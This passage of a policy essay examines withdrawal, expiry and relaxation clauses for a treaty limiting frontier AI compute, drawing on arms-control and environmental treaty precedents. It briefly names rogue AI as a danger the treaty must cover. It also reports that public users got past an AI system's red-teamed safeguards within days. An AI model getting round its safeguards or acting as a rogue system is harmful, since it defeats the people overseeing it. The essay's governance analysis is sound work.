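- Relaxation loosens the limits while the agreement continues. For example, the parties might raise a training limit from 10^24 to 10^25 operations once developers pass a safety test.
- Termination ends the agreement for everyone, whether through expiry, the consent of all the parties or a condition in the text.

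### Rules for a treaty without an exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets default rules for ending or leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party can leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

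Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach caused.

It is unclear how Article 56 would apply to a limit on AI. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes how Humphrey Waldock, one of the experts who prepared the rules, proposed that states could leave trade treaties and military alliances, but that disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. His colleagues couldn't agree on this list and settled for the vague phrase about a treaty's nature. The United States could therefore argue that a compute limit was technical cooperation, which it was free to leave, while China argued that it was disarmament. A state that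 tries to leave without meeting the rules remains a party and may be in breach. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave a human rights treaty that had no exit clause, and the UN rejected the attempt.

Article 62 may not help much either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the most likely fundamental change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But the negotiators would almost certainly discuss that possibility, and Article 62 doesn't cover changes they foresaw, so they would do better to address the danger in the treaty.

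China is a party to the Vienna Convention, but the United States has never ratified it. According to Helfer, it is an open question whether the convention's exit rules also bind states that are not parties, as customary law.

### Why easy exit both helps and hurts

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments sign more readily, and accept deeper obligations, if they can leave when an agreement turns out badly. But easy exit also tempts them to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. If leaving is too hard, they may refuse to sign, or may sign and then break the treaty.

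Suppose a government thinks it is equally likely to gain 10 every year or lose 15 every year from a ten-year limit, and it will find out which after one year. If it can't leave, it expects to lose 25 overall, so it refuses to sign. If it can leave with a year's notice, it loses 30 in the bad case and expects to gain 35 overall, so it signs. But its partner might have to spend 40 preparing data centres for inspection to gain 10 in each year the limit lasts. If the partner expects the government to leave after two years, it won't spend the money.

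*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, compared with fewer than half of the security agreements. The most common notice periods were twelve months and six months.

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, argues that conditions such as notice periods discourage opportunistic exit. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports from the same research that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when each party gains by breaking the rules while others keep them (an enforcement problem). They tend to have longer waiting periods before anyone may leave when a government may later want to abandon a policy it supports now (a commitment problem). An AI limit would face both problems, so past practice suggests a long notice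 period and a long waiting period. Peacock (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, notes that theorists also expect long notice periods to reduce free-riding on environmental treaties.

### How states have left earlier treaties

Finke surveyed the exit terms of existing agreements on weapons and the environment.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice for withdrawal | Who has used the clause |
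|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, no reason needed | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months, after extraordinary events | North Korea, though many members dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, after extraordinary events | United States |
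| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, after extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Ozone agreements, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months, after extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
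| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months, after extraordinary events, and not during an armed conflict | Nobody |

None of these agreements has criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. That makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, which the parties hope never to lift. But a limit on AI also holds back useful systems, so under most proposals it is meant to end eventually.

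The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either side could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice, and President George W. Bush argued that the treaty was preventing the country from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Russia was complying at the time. But each side could judge for itself which events were extraordinary, so Russia had no effective way to object.

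The six months' notice did Russia little harm, because missile defences take years to build. The first American interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004, two years after the treaty ended, but crews had started clearing the site in the summer of 2001, before the notice, and broke ground on the silos within days of the treaty's end. An AI developer with its chips already installed could get much further in six months. Perkovich thinks the decision to leave the treaty, together with the later American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement, has led many countries to question whether the United States is a trustworthy partner.

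In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that it had already completed the rest of the three-month notice period. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one and resuming it ten years later. The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

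The argument over dates mattered less than the plant North Korea had built while it was a member, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Other kinds of treaty guard against this sort of problem with duties that continue after a state leaves. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. An AI treaty could require a departing state to accept inspections of any chips and models it had received as a member. The state might refuse, but it would then clearly be in breach.

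New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in early 2021, days before the treaty ran out. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of non-compliance. Russia stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

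The expiry date had nothing to do with whether the limits were still useful, and it arrived when relations were too poor to negotiate new limits. Russia had also remained a party while denying the other side information it relied on. An AI agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal, so that the other parties could start preparing immediately.

### Deciding when to lift the limits

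Finke considers a limit on training compute, similar to the one in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, with NATO's members and China as parties. He proposes four tests for any condition that would relax it:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially or opponents of AI try to block it.
- Verifiability is how easily all the parties can tell whether developers or governments have met the condition.
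- Preservation of sovereignty is how far each government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Less fearful governments would care more about sovereignty and about conditions they could easily check.

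| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so ending the limit needs everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
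| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition, but hard to define. A council of experts could judge the overall risk, though governments might disagree with the council about how much weight to give unemployment or rogue AI. A narrower test would be easier to check but could mislead. In an example Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no tester got past them in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

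The high verifiability rating for an absence of incidents seems generous, since Finke accepts that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately. A few years without incidents under the limits would be weak evidence about the more powerful models that the limits had prevented.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 ozone convention, which left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops faster, Finke would impose the limits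 immediately and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows how to write good conditions, but it postpones a difficult negotiation. If the agreement lapses unless everyone agrees to extend it, the country that most wants to race can end it by refusing every proposal. If it continues until everyone agrees to end it, the country that benefits most from the limits can keep them forever. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let others outvote it.

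A fixed compute limit would also become less strict in effect as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years the same number of operations would achieve what had required 243 times as many at the start. Unless the agreement also restricted research, the parties might have to lower the limit several times to keep its effect the same.

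### How much notice is enough

Finke would let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would then need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest recorded construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, while the fastest planned one-gigawatt site would take twelve. Four months is short notice compared with past agreements, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

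The members are free before the data centre is ready only if

time to notice construction + notice period ≤ construction time.

If withdrawal requires four months' notice and a build takes four months, the parties would have to detect the build on its first day to be able to withdraw by the time it was finished. If the build takes twelve months, they could take eight months to detect it. A large existing lead would give them more time, as would a long training run after the build was finished.

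The calculation changes if the danger comes from the departing member. Before giving notice, it could collect training data, test its code in small training runs, buy chips that it claimed were for running existing models, and finish a data centre. Much of this would be legal under a compute limit, and some of it would be invisible from outside. The member could then start its large run the day the notice expired.

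If the other members need twelve months to build and start only when they receive the notice, four months' notice would give the departing member an eight-month head start. If satellites had revealed its data centre six months before the notice and the others had started then, the head start would be two months. The others would need a full year's notice to be safe from a departure they hadn't detected, but a year would be too long to wait if an outsider could build in four months.

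However, if members kept large data centres for running existing models, they could use the same chips for training and might respond to a departure within weeks, without waiting for new construction. Four months would then be plenty of time, unless the departing member had also secretly improved its algorithms. On the earlier assumption, a threefold improvement would equal a year of normal progress.

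The parties could set different notice periods for different reasons for leaving. A member might leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was preparing a training run above the limit, but only after a year for any other reason. The parties could also avoid withdrawals by raising the limit for everyone. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but agreed to allow 16 inches if Japan didn't accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose and the treaty continued. With a similar clause in an AI agreement, members could match an outsider's progress and keep their inspections.

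If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause, because of the disputes over the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties. Omitting the clause might make the agreement more durable, but a government that feared permanent restrictions would be much harder to persuade to sign.

### Which clauses answer which fears

Governments that want the same limits can disagree about whether to make them permanent. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces this to different ideas about what causes war. People who blame particular weapons for war tend to want permanent limits on them, while those who seek general disarmament or a military advantage more often treat an agreement as a step in a longer plan.

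If parties fear that limits will outlast the danger, the best remedy is to set conditions for relaxing those limits, or an expiry date if the parties can't agree on conditions. Withdrawal is a clumsy remedy, because one member's departure could destroy the whole agreement when only one limit had become unnecessary. If a government fears that the inspectorate will become permanent, the inspectorate needs its own expiry date, so that it closes unless members renew its mandate.

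Regular renewal gives a country that fears being locked into the current ranking a chance to demand better terms, as Indonesia and others wanted for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Stronger countries may also benefit from renegotiating. Perkovich argues that when the military balance shifts, the disadvantaged side becomes interested in cheating or leaving, so adjusting the limits may be the only way to keep it in the agreement.

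A right to leave is worth little to a country like Larch, which gave up its own AI programme in return for American models. It mainly fears that the United States will leave or demand new terms. A long notice period for the United States and a right to keep the models it already had would protect Larch better. Smaller developers that fear rules written for large companies would gain little from any of these exit clauses, because national laws could stay in force after the treaty ended.

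None of the clauses does much to reassure a government that mainly fears falling behind another member. If the United States can leave after four months, so can China, and each has to worry about what the other is preparing. A longer notice period gives each side more warning, but it also delays a side's response if that side decides the other is cheating.
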